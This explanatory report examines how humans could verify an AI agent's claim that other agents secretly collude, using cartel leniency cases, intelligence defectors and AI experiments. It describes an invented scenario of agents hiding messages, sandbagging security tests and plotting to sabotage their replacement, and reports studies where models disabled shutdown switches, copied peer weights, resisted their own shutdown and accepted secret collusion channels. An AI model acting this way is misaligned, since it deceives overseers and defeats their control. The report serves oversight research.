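# Checking an AI defector's account of a secret coalition of AI agents

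## The problem: an accusation about something humans cannot see

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, reading files, running programs and sending messages. Companies have begun to run agents in groups, where one writes software, another checks it and others deploy it. These agents could coordinate in ways that the humans in charge never asked for and do not notice. If one agent then reported the coordination, the humans would have to judge its account of something they cannot see.

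In an invented case, a payments company uses a few dozen AI agents to work on its software. One that fixes bugs tells the engineer on duty that the agents that review code, run tests and install new releases have had a secret agreement for six weeks, and that it took part itself until last Friday. It says the three pass notes to one another in a configuration file. It also says they are much better at breaking into computer systems than their scores on the company's security test suggest, because they get questions wrong on purpose. The company plans to replace the three with a newer model next month, and the bug-fixing agent says they intend to make the changeover fail. The engineer opens the configuration file and sees ordinary settings. When she asks the three agents about the agreement, they all deny it.

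In this report, a *bloc* is a group of AI agents that secretly coordinate against the interests or instructions of the humans responsible for them. The *accuser*, or defector, is the agent that comes forward, and the *accused* are the agents it names. The *disclosure* is the accuser's whole statement, including any evidence provided with it. No confirmed case of such a disclosure is publicly known, so anything useful about checking one has to come from cartel law, human defectors, economic theory and experiments on AI models.

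### Why humans might want an agent to defect

Competition authorities have long dealt with secret groups in the form of cartels, which are firms that privately agree to fix prices or share out a market. Many authorities offer cartel members *leniency*, a promise of a smaller fine or none for a member that confesses and supplies evidence. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of the European trucks cartel, in which the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, received full immunity and avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion euros, while Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco got reductions that depended on when and how far they cooperated. The offer puts pressure on members even before anyone confesses, because each knows that another could reach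 the authority first and that latecomers get less. Authorities still look for corroboration of a confession, meaning support from a source that does not depend on the firm that confessed.

The same reasoning could apply to AI agents. Under the scheme that Idowu and colleagues propose, the first agent to stop colluding and hand over the relevant logs would face no sanctions or other losses, and agents that reported later would benefit less. A member can supply evidence that an outside observer would struggle to find, such as the key to a hidden code. A coalition is also harder to hold together when each member has a reason to report it, even if none ever does.

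The threat behind the offer is weaker than it is for firms. Operators can easily reset, copy or retrain an agent, so there may be no one left to punish. Agents could also take turns colluding and reporting to collect the reward. But the most important problem for the engineer is that the reports she receives may be false or hard to check. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may learn to file false reports against competitors. They add that a human whistleblower brings documents or emails, while an agent may bring summaries, probabilities or opaque internal data that are hard to validate. If checking is slow and laborious, false alarms alone could overwhelm the people doing it.

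### Four explanations of one disclosure

Even if the bug-fixing agent's story is true, it may be incomplete, because a member of a bloc may know only its own part.

The accusation may be *misdirection*, meant to draw attention away from something worse, even if it is partly true. Suppose the three accused agents do pass notes, but the notes are harmless, and the bug-fixer never mentions its real partner, the agent that manages the company's passwords. Every detail the engineer checks will turn out to be true, so she shuts down the three agents and stops investigating.

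Or the accuser may want a rival out of the way. For example, the review agent may have been rejecting the bug-fixer's work, and the company gives more tasks to agents with a good record. If the bug-fixer's training has rewarded whatever raises its share of the work, it may accuse the review agent for that reason, even without a grudge. The result is a *fabricated accusation*, a disclosure that the accuser knows to be materially false, whether it invents the whole story or distorts an innocent fact. A reporting deposit, a stake that the accuser loses if humans reject its report, is meant to deter fabricated accusations, but it does little about an accuser that believes what it reports.

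The accuser may be sincerely mistaken. Three agents built on the same model will tend to write alike and make similar choices, and the bug-fixer may have taken the resemblance for an agreement. Idowu and colleagues count this among the basic problems of monitoring, because shared training data or similar designs can produce behavior that looks like coordination. An agent can also pick up a false belief from other agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) got ideologies to spread by persuasion through small teams of coding agents, and some agents wrote in their memory files that they were members of a "sovereign network". The researchers judge the present risk to be limited.

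A motive to accuse does not settle which explanation is right. MAN saved about 1.2 billion euros by confessing, and the cartel was real.

### Past acts, capabilities and intentions

The disclosure in the example mixes claims that need quite different kinds of proof. The claim that the three agents passed notes is about past acts, which can leave traces. Idowu and colleagues recommend that operators keep the messages between agents with their times and routes, a trace of each agent's actions, and a record of what each agent reads from and writes to memory. With such logs, the engineer could see which agent changed the configuration file, and when. But if the accuser may have been able to write to the log or the file, a match with the accusation proves little. Even a complete log may be unreadable, because language models can hide a message inside innocent text. A key that the accuser supplies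 helps only if it also works on text that the accuser could neither have written nor selected.

The claim about hacking ability concerns capabilities, so a demonstration would confirm it. If the review agent breaks into a well-built test system, it can break into systems of that kind, whatever its earlier score. A failure would hardly refute the claim, because the agent is accused of *sandbagging*, deliberately performing below its ability on a test.

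Intentions are the hardest to check because nothing has happened yet. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next except what someone, or the model itself, writes down and feeds back in, so a plan that has lasted six weeks must be stored in a memory file, a shared document or the model's trained dispositions. A written plan would be strong evidence, but a disposition can only be inferred from preparations, from what the agent does in a staged test that appears to give it a chance to resist replacement, or from signs of a plan in its written reasoning or internal activity. An agent that resists replacement in a test may still have no agreement with anyone.

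Confirming one kind of claim is only weak evidence for the others. An accuser trying to mislead humans would choose its checkable details carefully, and would expect humans who confirmed its claims about the notes to believe its claims about the plot too.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

The usual measure is the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the bloc exists than if it does not. In symbols it is P(evidence | bloc) / P(evidence | no bloc). Suppose the accuser explains that the notes are hidden in blank spaces at the ends of lines, and the engineer finds such spaces on the dates it gave. With invented numbers:

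- If the accuser could not edit the file: 0.60 / 0.02 = 30.
- If the accuser could edit the file: 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5.

Multiplying the earlier odds by the ratio gives the new odds. If the engineer began with odds of 1 to 100, a ratio of 30 raises them to 30 to 100, a probability of about 23%. A ratio of 1.5 raises the probability to only about 1.5%. The value of the same discovery as evidence depends almost entirely on who had access to the file.

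The ratio also depends on the two explanations being compared. The blank spaces are equally probable whether the accuser is telling the whole truth or exposing three minor partners to protect a fourth. The ratio between those two explanations is therefore 1, and more evidence of the same kind will not change it.

### Whether models protect one another

Checking such an accusation would not be worth an engineer's time if models never acted on one another's behalf. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, Potter and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers. (An earlier version, which the press covered that April, included seven models; Claude Opus 4.5 was added later.) Each model worked as an agent at a fictional company and was given a routine task that, if done faithfully, would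 lead to the shutdown of a second agent, its peer. Nobody told the model to protect the peer.

*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a later study by the same team, reuses the design and describes it in detail. The model knew its peer only from a memory file that summarised 47 rounds of trust games, in which players can share money or keep it. The file gave a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. In one job the model graded the peer's answers, whose true score was too low for the peer to stay in service. A variant added a settings file that contained the shutdown switch. In another job the model had to move files off a server that was due to close, but only files from 2025 or later. This rule excluded the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a model), which were in a file from 2024. To check for pretence, the researchers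 compared runs in which they told the model that the company was reviewing its decisions with runs in which they told it that nobody was. They also subtracted the rate at which models inflated grades when no shutdown was at stake, so that ordinary generous grading would not count as protecting the peer.

All eight models protected their peers in some way, at rates of up to 99%. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) gives figures for individual models from the seven-model version. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown switch for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task and called the shutdown unethical. Models gave some protection even to bad peers. They also treated their own shutdown differently when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro prevented its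 own shutdown in 31% of trials with a peer and 1% without.

Others have found similar results, though with some variation. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong with 50 runs per condition, found the same trend in most scenarios. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports a separate experiment on four models. Telling GPT-4o about a peer raised its rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43%, and telling Gemini 3 Flash raised its rate from 2% to 83%. Some models in that experiment refused openly or complied in full.

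These models shielded one another in staged tests, but they are not a bloc. The peer took no action, the two agents made no agreement, and the reasons for the behaviour are unknown, though role-play and an overextended idea of harm are among the candidates. The results do undermine any plan to have one agent grade or investigate another and treat its verdict as neutral. They also include a small example of a confession that can be checked. In one run of the later study, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the date on its peer's weights so that the file would qualify for transfer, copied it, and then wrote in its closing report that it had done so because of the high trust score. The command log shows the same steps.

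*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to a secret agreement. Four agents played a bluffing game or competed for apples in a shared orchard. The researchers offered an agent a private channel or secret hints and told it plainly that the tool was unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted then chose a partner, which could decline. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused. When the wording was neutral, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the private channel in 58% of offers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it in all of them.

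GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret hints, but only 3% of the offers produced an alliance because it nearly always chose Claude as its partner and Claude declined. An agent in Claude's position would be a useful witness because it would know of an attempted alliance without having joined it. Still, these were pairs of agents playing games, and the experimenters supplied the means of collusion. Agents' willingness to accept a secret channel doesn't show that they would build one, bring in others and keep it going for six weeks.

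### Collusion without awareness

Leniency assumes that a member knows it has something to confess. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) shows how that assumption can fail. In each of 42 runs, two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. Prices still settled above the competitive level, and under one version of the instructions total profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. The pattern held when the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2.

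The notes the agents wrote to themselves between periods do not read like a conspiracy. Most of those that mention a price war advise avoiding one, as a cautious manager might. But when Fish and colleagues rewound a run and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence advising against a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices.

Such an agent could deny in good faith that it belongs to a cartel. On leniency, Idowu and colleagues conclude that an agent with no internal representation of collusion has nothing to defect from. The report would have to come from a third agent that noticed the prices, and that agent could easily describe what it saw as a secret pact. The harm would be real, but there would be no agreement, and an engineer who searched for hidden messages would find none.

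## What cartel authorities require before they believe a confessing firm

Members of a cartel usually know what they agreed to, and competition authorities have decades of practice deciding how far to trust one that confesses. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, has rewarded confessions since 1996. According to the Commission's *Leniency* page, the current rules are in the 2006 Leniency Notice. They make it fairly easy for a firm to set off an investigation, but the Commission needs much more before it can fine the firms accused.

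### From the first call to the final decision

To receive immunity, a firm must be the first to disclose a secret cartel it took part in. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Leniency* (2022), the firm must provide either information that lets officials carry out a targeted inspection (a surprise search in which they know where to go and what to look for) or evidence that lets the Commission establish the infringement. The Commission does not grant immunity if it already had enough evidence of its own.

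To meet the inspection threshold, officials need only a good reason to look in a particular place. They do not have to believe the firm. The engineer at the payments company could apply the same standard. A statement that names a file and a six-week period is enough to justify searching the logs, but shutting anything down would require much more evidence.

Siemens took the other route in 2007, under an earlier version of the notice. According to a judgment on the legal database Lexploria, Areva already had conditional immunity for reporting a suspected cartel in power transformers in four European countries when Siemens applied, on the day the inspections began. Eight days later, Siemens supplied evidence of something Areva's report had not covered, a verbal "Gentlemen's Agreement" under which European and Japanese producers stayed out of each other's markets.

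A firm that is not ready can ask for a marker, which holds its place in the queue, usually for a month, while it investigates itself. It can also stay anonymous at first and give the Commission a descriptive list of its evidence. If the listed evidence would be enough, the firm must then hand it over, and it must match the list.

The application consists of a corporate statement, which is the firm's account of the cartel, and whatever documents the firm has, especially those from the time of the events. The applicant must have left the cartel, unless the Commission wants it to appear to remain a member until the inspections. It must not have destroyed, falsified or concealed evidence. Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, adds that it must keep its current employees available for interview. The Commission grants conditional immunity once the evidence passes the threshold,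 but according to the European Union's *Roundtable on challenges and co-ordination of leniency programmes* (2018), immunity becomes final only when the whole case ends, so the firm can still lose it before then.

Firms that come later can get only a reduction in their fine, and their evidence must have "significant added value". The Commission assesses how much the evidence strengthens its case compared with what is already in its file. The first firm to pass this test gets 30% to 50% off its fine, the second 20% to 30%, and any others up to 20%. If a firm is the first to supply compelling evidence that the cartel was more serious or lasted longer than the Commission knew, the Commission ignores those extra facts when it sets that firm's fine.

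According to *Disincentives to leniency* (2018), an article by the law firm WilmerHale, most EU cartel investigations begin with an immunity application, but the applicant's evidence alone is rarely enough for a decision to impose fines. Firms that come forward later supply much of the rest.

### Why old documents outrank new statements

The Commission generally gives more weight to evidence from the time of the events than to later evidence. It prefers direct evidence, such as notes of a cartel meeting, to indirect evidence, such as travel records that place someone in the right city. It also prefers evidence that is conclusive by itself to evidence that needs a lot of support. Corporate statements generally need support, which can come from older documents or another applicant's statement.

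Notes taken at a cartel meeting are credible because the writer wanted to remember what the members had agreed and, with no investigation yet under way, had no reason to mislead an investigator. Such documents can also clear people. *Facts are chiels that winna ding* (Forrester, 2012) describes a case about Italian flat glass in which the Commission said that a manager had attended a meeting. A letter written before anyone suspected an investigation indicated that he had not, and the court believed the letter. The same judges found that the Commission had reversed the meaning of a handwritten note by leaving out nine words, so even a document from the time is reliable evidence only if the court sees an accurate copy.

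Authorities in the United States and Britain also ask for little at the start and more later. A firm's lawyer can obtain a marker by telling the US Department of Justice that he or she has found some information or evidence of a violation. The firm need not yet be certain that it broke the law, but the department requires an admission before it issues a conditional leniency letter.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA's) *Applications for leniency and no-action in cartel cases* (2025) covers applications made since 28 October 2025. The CMA can withdraw leniency if the information proves insufficient for a credible investigation, if a later applicant adds nothing significant, or if the applicant fails to cooperate or acts in bad faith. The guidance also covers how firms can avoid tampering with evidence during their own enquiries. In close calls, the CMA decides in the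 applicant's favour. That is a sensible way to encourage confessions, but granting an applicant leniency does not establish that the firms it names are guilty.

### Why the court believed Mr Verluca

*JFE Engineering v Commission* (2004) shows what happens when the accused deny every important allegation. The Court of First Instance (now the General Court, which hears challenges to Commission decisions) decided the case. In 1999 the Commission had fined four European and four Japanese makers of seamless steel tubes for the oil and gas industry. It found that they had met about twice a year as the "Europe-Japan Club" and agreed to stay out of one another's home markets, under rules they called the "Fundamentals".

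Much of the case rested on evidence from a Mr Verluca, who ran the oil and gas business of Vallourec, one of the European producers. In December 1994 inspectors had seized documents, many of which he had written. Officials visited Vallourec in September 1996 and asked him about the documents. He described the agreement, the products it covered and roughly how long it had lasted, and in October he listed the usual participants and five meetings. Vallourec received a 40% reduction in its fine, worth about 5.4 million euros by the formula in the judgment. The four Japanese firms did not deny that there had been meetings, but said they had not made the agreement he described.

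The court found Verluca's statements particularly credible, for these reasons:

- He answered on behalf of Vallourec, and a company's answer carries more weight than an employee's.
- His position obliged him to act in the company's interests, so he could not have confessed lightly.
- He had attended the meetings himself.
- He answered in writing and after reflection. He had known for more than 18 months that the Commission had his documents, he had two weeks to prepare his October statement, and he sent a copy to a lawyer. He confirmed and added to his account in December 1997.
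- The confession went against the interests of Vallourec, which was under investigation.
- He admitted more than officials could have inferred from the documents. The court took this as a sign that he had resolved to tell the truth, unless special circumstances suggested otherwise.

Verluca's presence at the meetings shows that he could have known the facts, and his long reflection makes a slip or a misunderstanding unlikely. Only the points about interest and extra admissions help much in judging whether he was honest.

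The point about interest is also weaker than it sounds, because the Commission already held Verluca's papers and, by his own account, the cartel had ended more than a year earlier. Stephan's *An Empirical Assessment of the European Leniency Notice* found that most rewards under the 1996 rules, which gave Vallourec its reduction, went to members of cartels that were failing or had already failed. A firm in that position gives up little by confessing, although it still exposes itself to a fine.

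### The theory that the confession was misdirection

The Japanese firms argued that the European producers had admitted to an agreement with them in order to distract the Commission from a more serious offence. On this theory, the Europeans had divided Europe among themselves, which would have brought higher fines. The Japanese firms pointed out that Vallourec had gained a 40% reduction in its fine and had avoided a separate fine over contracts with other European producers.

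The court did not accept this theory. It reasoned that confessing to one agreement did not necessarily hide the other, and that Vallourec was unlikely to have admitted one market-sharing scheme while concealing a similar one based on some of the same facts. If the Commission had then uncovered the concealed scheme, Vallourec would have helped to prove its own offence and lost any substantial reduction in its fine. Other evidence also counted against the theory. Dalmine, another European producer, had told the Commission about meetings among the Europeans alone, and Verluca had described the Fundamentals as protecting every member's home market, including those of the Europeans.

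The accused had a point about the contracts. The Commission had found that they were a second infringement but imposed no extra fine, reasoning that they only served the main agreement. The court thought this went too far, since the contracts restricted competition in their own right. But the Commission already had the contracts, so Verluca's confession had not kept it from finding them.

The court's reasoning is sound when the two offences share people, meetings and papers. Confessing only to the lesser offence is then a dangerous way to hide the greater one, because investigators who follow up the confession are likely to discover the greater offence too. A partial confession is much safer for the firm when the offences have nothing in common.

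### How much support a contested statement needs

The court believed Verluca but did not decide the case on his word alone. When several accused firms contest one firm's admission, the admission is not adequate proof against them unless other evidence supports it. The more reliable the admission, the less support it needs. Because Verluca was so credible, the court required less corroboration, in both precision and depth, than it would have for a weaker witness. A document could support him by confirming significant parts of the agreement, so long as it did not plainly contradict him on the essentials. If the evidence as a whole confirmed that the agreement existed and confirmed some of its details, his word alone might be enough to prove the other details.

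The supporting evidence varied widely in quality. Vallourec's internal notes from 1990 mentioned the Fundamentals without explaining them, which suggested that their readers already knew the rules. Verluca had written several of the notes himself, so those were not independent evidence, but they were still valuable because he wrote them years before he had any reason to persuade the Commission of anything. Staff at Corus, a British producer, complained in papers from 1993 that the Japanese were selling too much in British waters, and referred to limits the Japanese had accepted.

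One document was a table that gave European producers 100% of the European market and Japanese producers 100% of the Japanese one. It came from an anonymous informer, who said it came from a commercial agent of one of the participants. It had no date and no known author. The court agreed that this reduced the table's credibility but refused to exclude it, because specific details matched other documents. The table also contradicted Verluca's account of how some Latin American producers had responded to the club, and the court found both slightly less credible as a result.

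Mr Biasizzo, a former Dalmine employee, was a more independent source. He had described the producers' clubs to an Italian prosecutor in June 1995, during a corruption inquiry and more than a year before Verluca's statement. The court gave his account extra weight because he could have faced criminal consequences for lying to a prosecutor. His account of how the firms divided up contracts differed slightly from Verluca's, but the court found that they agreed on the main point.

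Some of the best support for Verluca's account came from the accused firms. Verluca had listed a meeting in Cannes on 16 March 1994. More than a year later, Nippon Steel told the Commission that its manager for tube exports had travelled to Cannes from 14 to 17 March, that it had no customers there and that it could not explain the trip. The Commission ranks travel records as only indirect evidence, but Verluca could not have planted this one. Another of the Japanese firms, now part of JFE, acknowledged that European producers had asked it to respect their home markets, though it denied having agreed.

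The court was willing to rely on Verluca's word alone for one disputed detail but not for another. He had said that the agreement covered line pipe, used to carry oil and gas. Only one other item clearly confirmed this, a reply from a Mr Becher of the German producer Mannesmann, who had no first-hand knowledge. The court accepted the reply, and added that Verluca's word would have been enough, given how much of the rest of his statement had been confirmed. On the end of the cartel, he had said only that the contacts stopped a little more than a year before September 1996, which the Commission took to mean the beginning of 1995. But there was no trace of the meeting that should have taken place in autumn 1994, and the court found Verluca's statement truthful but too vague to prove a date by itself. It therefore moved the end back to 1 July 1994.

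### Confessions that exaggerate

Forrester, a lawyer at White & Case in Brussels, thinks the courts trust confessions too readily. A firm that pleads guilty in the hope of a lower fine is as self-interested as one that pleads innocence, so he sees no reason to presume that the confession is more accurate. The courts reply that an applicant caught misleading the Commission would lose its reward, but Forrester doubts that this is enough of a deterrent. He also notes that lawyers usually write the corporate statement, and that the accused have no right to question the employees behind it.

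He worries in particular that leniency gives a firm a way to hurt a rival. Even without inventing a cartel, the firm can describe careless gossip between salespeople as a serious conspiracy, or speculate about what other firms were doing. The General Court has also called for some caution, because the main participants in a cartel may play down their own part and exaggerate everyone else's.

One of Forrester's two examples is a case about electrical switchgear, in which the engineering firm ABB received full immunity. The Commission and the General Court accepted the account of its former employee Mr Mayr, though nobody cross-examined him in Brussels. Lawyers did cross-examine him in the New Zealand High Court, where the case failed, partly because the judge did not find him convincing. The judge thought Mayr was over-zealous, a man who had spent much of his career on cartel business and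 was determined to present the cartel as a great success that took in the whole industry. He did not suggest that Mayr was deliberately misleading. An honest insider can therefore overstate how large and well organised a group is.

In the other example, which concerns bananas, Forrester says that Chiquita accused its competitor Dole and that the European Commission was unimpressed until Chiquita had embellished the story over several versions. He argues that the investigation then found imprudence but no cartel. The Commission, however, held that regularly exchanging pricing information was illegal in itself, and it still lists the case among its cartel decisions.

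Neither case is a proven false application, and the Commission's record gives little evidence of how often firms lie. By October 2022 the Commission had withdrawn conditional immunity only once, from a tobacco processor called Deltafina, which had told other cartel members about its application. This could be because outright lies are rare or because the Commission seldom catches them.

### The same reasons applied to an AI accuser

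Even if the bug-fixing agent is as forthcoming as Verluca was, it speaks only for itself. Verluca answered for Vallourec, a company that had records, staff and money, and that stood to pay if the answer proved wrong. The agent is one running copy of a model, and another copy with a different memory file might give the engineer a different account. Ten copies that agreed would hardly count as ten witnesses, because they had the same training and may have read the same notes. The engineer cannot rely on professional duty either, because whether the agent serves the company's interests, as instructed, is part of what she is trying to find out.

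The court's point about direct knowledge applies better here. If logs that the accuser could not edit show that it exchanged notes with the other three agents, it was in a position to know what the notes contained. It could still be lying, but it would not be merely guessing. But a freshly started copy that only reads stored notes and reports their contents is more like Becher, who relied on what others in his company knew, than like Verluca.

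Time to reflect adds less credibility to an agent's statement than it did to Verluca's. The engineer should still ask for a careful written answer, because it may help an agent correct honest mistakes. But a dishonest agent could use the same opportunity to remove contradictions, and could do in minutes what might take a person weeks. Verluca also kept to his story for 15 months, which an agent can do by rereading its earlier statement.

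A confession goes against an agent's interests only if the agent loses something by confessing. If its operators may reset it anyway, it could have very little to lose. If they promise it amnesty, or give it the work of the agents it accuses, it may gain by confessing, and Forrester's objection then applies more strongly to it than to a firm. It is also unclear whether a penalty matters to a model as a fine matters to a company. The engineer could trust a confession for being against the agent's interests only if the agent really lost something by confessing and there was evidence that such losses affected its behaviour.

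Extra admissions impressed the court because each one could add to Vallourec's liability. An AI agent with little to lose can make as many as it likes, so its extra admissions are useful only if humans can later check them against a record that the agent could neither see nor change, as the Commission could with the trip to Cannes.

The court's answer to the misdirection theory also applies poorly to the bug-fixer. Vallourec would have run a serious risk by confessing to half of a connected scheme. But if the bug-fixer's real partner is the agent that manages passwords, their arrangement may share no files or messages with the one the bug-fixer reports. Even if the engineer later found the hidden arrangement, the bug-fixer might not suffer for having concealed it.

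Old documents remain good evidence only if someone other than the confessor has been holding them. The notes from 1990 were persuasive partly because inspectors had seized Verluca's papers in 1994, well before he confessed. An AI agent can write six weeks of plausible notes in a few minutes and put any dates on them.

The rule on contested statements still applies in full, because it does not depend on what kind of witness the accuser is. But the agent has not earned the lower corroboration requirement that Verluca received. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the engineer starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the accusation is true and wants to reach 20 to 1, or about 95%, before she acts against the accused. She needs a combined likelihood ratio of 2,000. If a confession as credible as Verluca's has a ratio of 50, the independent evidence needs a ratio of 40. If the agent's word has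 a ratio of only 3, the independent evidence needs a ratio of about 670.

Copying the court's approach to the evidence on line pipe would also be unwise. The court was ready to believe Verluca on one point because other evidence had confirmed what he said on others. That was reasonable because the judges already had grounds to think he was honest.

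## Human defectors whose claims could not be checked

The European Commission can search an accused firm's offices, but an intelligence service can rarely search a foreign government's, so a defector's account may be almost its only evidence. The engineer at the payments company is between the two. She has logs and can run tests, but the accuser's account may be her only evidence of what the three accused agents intend.

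Intelligence services that could not check a defector's claims have both doubted genuine defectors and believed false ones. The CIA locked up a Soviet defector whom it later accepted as genuine, and American analysts believed an Iraqi who had invented his story. Even criminal courts, which have police to investigate for them, have convicted people on the word of unreliable accomplices.

### Yuri Nosenko, whom the CIA disbelieved

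In June 1962 Yuri Nosenko, an officer in the Soviet security service (the KGB), approached the CIA in Geneva, where he was watching over the Soviet delegation to a disarmament conference. He said a woman had stolen 900 Swiss francs of official money from him, and he offered to sell two secrets for 2,000 francs. One was that the KGB had recruited an American sergeant who repaired code machines at the embassy in Moscow. The other was that a Soviet official whom the CIA thought it had recruited was under KGB control. According to *The Monster Plot*, a reinvestigation of the case that the CIA commissioned in 1976, both secrets turned out to be true.

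By 11 June Nosenko's case officers had cabled Washington that they had conclusively proved him genuine. This was premature, because a hostile service will give a false defector some true secrets to pass on. Headquarters then distrusted him too readily. Another KGB officer, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had defected six months earlier and told the CIA that the KGB was running an enormous programme of disinformation against the West. He had also warned of false defectors. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, later recalled that everything he heard about Nosenko clashed with what Golitsyn had said. He also found the story of the drunken evening and the missing money hard to believe. To anyone who accepted Golitsyn's warning, a later defector who contradicted Golitsyn seemed to confirm it.

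Nosenko defected in February 1964, leaving his wife and two daughters in Moscow. The CIA suspected he was a plant, so it confined him, part of the time in a vault, and interrogated him. A CIA memo written that March argued that he had supplied so little useful intelligence that this alone cast doubt on him. A later internal critique called the memo wrong and pointed out that nobody had consulted the three officers with the experience to judge. Those who believed he was part of a plot also held his plainly valuable information against him, reasoning that the more valuable it was, the larger the coming deception must be.

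The CIA itself caused some of the contradictions in his story. *The Monster Plot* traces the case against him partly to faulty records of the conversations with him, misunderstandings about his life and errors in the headquarters files. It also cites a lack of systematic interrogation, even though the CIA held him for a long time.

The CIA resolved the case in Nosenko's favour by the end of the 1960s, and he later worked for the agency as a consultant and lecturer, according to the encyclopedia article *Yuri Nosenko*. In an April 1966 letter quoted in the CIA study, CIA officer Leonard McCoy wrote that the suspicion had a "morbid effect" on the collection of intelligence about the Soviet Union.

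One of the case officers, Tennent Bagley, never accepted the verdict. He had compiled an 885-page report on the anomalies in Nosenko's accounts and later wrote a book about the case. The Washington Times (2007) reviewed the book with some sympathy but also recommended a long rebuttal by another CIA officer, Richards Heuer. Bagley's main argument, as *Yuri Nosenko* summarises it, was that none of Nosenko's leads exposed an active Soviet source who still had access to secrets and was not already under suspicion, so the KGB would have lost little by giving them away. Nosenko's defenders replied that the FBI had developed a list of espionage cases from his information, and that the KGB would not have sacrificed so much.

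Bagley's question was the right one, because a true detail is evidence against misdirection only if a deceiver would have been unwilling to reveal it. But the question is useful only to someone who would trust a defector more for revealing something that damaged their former side, and believers in the plot had ruled that out.

### Curveball, whom the analysts believed

"Curveball" was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories to hide them from United Nations inspectors. He said he had worked on the project and had been present when an accident killed 12 workers in 1998. The foreign service passed his account to American military intelligence, which circulated almost 100 reports of it between January 2000 and September 2001. In October 2002 the American agencies stated with high confidence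 that Iraq had biological weapons. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry into the mistake, that judgement was based largely on Curveball's account, which he had made up.

The foreign service would not let the Americans question Curveball. It told them that he refused to speak to Americans, and several times that he spoke no English. One American did meet him, in May 2000, to find out whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive, but the American noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. The military officers who circulated the reports did not try to check him. They thought their job was to pass the reports on, and that analysts should decide whether he was credible. But analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically possible,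 and for years nobody established whether he had been where he said he was.

The technical detail in the defector's account impressed almost everyone. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, but even it was inclined to believe much of what he said because it was so detailed. According to a CIA memo, American contractors had also built a working version of his design. But *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later concluded that only drawings existed. Even a working copy would have proved little, since a chemical engineer can describe a workable laboratory that nobody ever built.

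Three other sources appeared to confirm his account, with one report each. The CIA and a foreign service judged one of them, who came from an Iraqi exile group, to be a fabricator. The military issued a fabrication notice about him in May 2002 but never withdrew his original report, and by July analysts were using it again. Another source took back his claim in October 2003. The agencies nevertheless attributed their judgement to multiple sources. The WMD Commission found that daily briefings on the subject gave readers the impression that confirmation was mounting, even when every item came from one man.

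At a heated meeting in December 2002, a CIA operations officer argued against trusting Curveball. She said the supposed confirmation showed only that he had been to certain places, and that he could have taken other facts from published material. His reports had also improved markedly over time and then fallen off once he had permission to stay in his new country. An analyst answered that the information was detailed, accurate and supported by another source, and the analyst prevailed. Secretary of State Colin Powell never heard about these doubts before he used Curveball's claims at the United Nations in February 2003.

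There was already physical evidence against the story. In 2001, two foreign intelligence services had noticed that satellite pictures showed a wall across the route the mobile laboratories were supposed to take. American analysts discounted this, suggesting that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites. When inspectors found no laboratories, the analysts took this as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well.

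Investigators discredited Curveball's story once they could enter Iraq and ask about him. The supposed designers of the laboratories had never heard of him. His employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the project began there, and travel records showed he was abroad at the time of the fatal accident. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the six-foot wall. The agency concluded that he had probably lied to obtain permanent asylum. As with the Japanese manager's trip to Cannes, someone other than the accuser had kept the record. The equivalent for an AI accuser is a log, outside its control, that shows whether it was running and which files it could read on the dates in its story.

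### Hussein Kamel, whom people believed in part

Unlike Curveball, who had no access to the secrets he described, Hussein Kamel had more access to Iraq's weapons secrets than almost anyone. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run Iraq's weapons programmes before he defected to Jordan in August 1995. On 22 August he spoke with UN inspectors for about three hours. The minutes survive as the *Note for the File* of UNSCOM, the UN inspection commission. Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its biological and chemical weapons and its missiles, and that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. He said Iraq had kept blueprints, moulds for missile parts and two launchers so that it could start again.

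Kamel had been at the top of the regime and had no obvious reason to understate the danger. He said he meant to work against the regime, and claiming that it still had the weapons would have served that purpose better. But he contradicted himself in the interview, saying that the biological weapons were destroyed after the inspectors' first visits and then, a moment later, that they were destroyed before the inspectors came. Some of his answers are also worth little because the inspectors asked leading questions. When he mentioned very few biological missile warheads, Rolf Ekeus, who led the inspectors, suggested 25, and Kamel agreed. Iraq later declared 25, but this does little to support Kamel's account because Ekeus had supplied the number.

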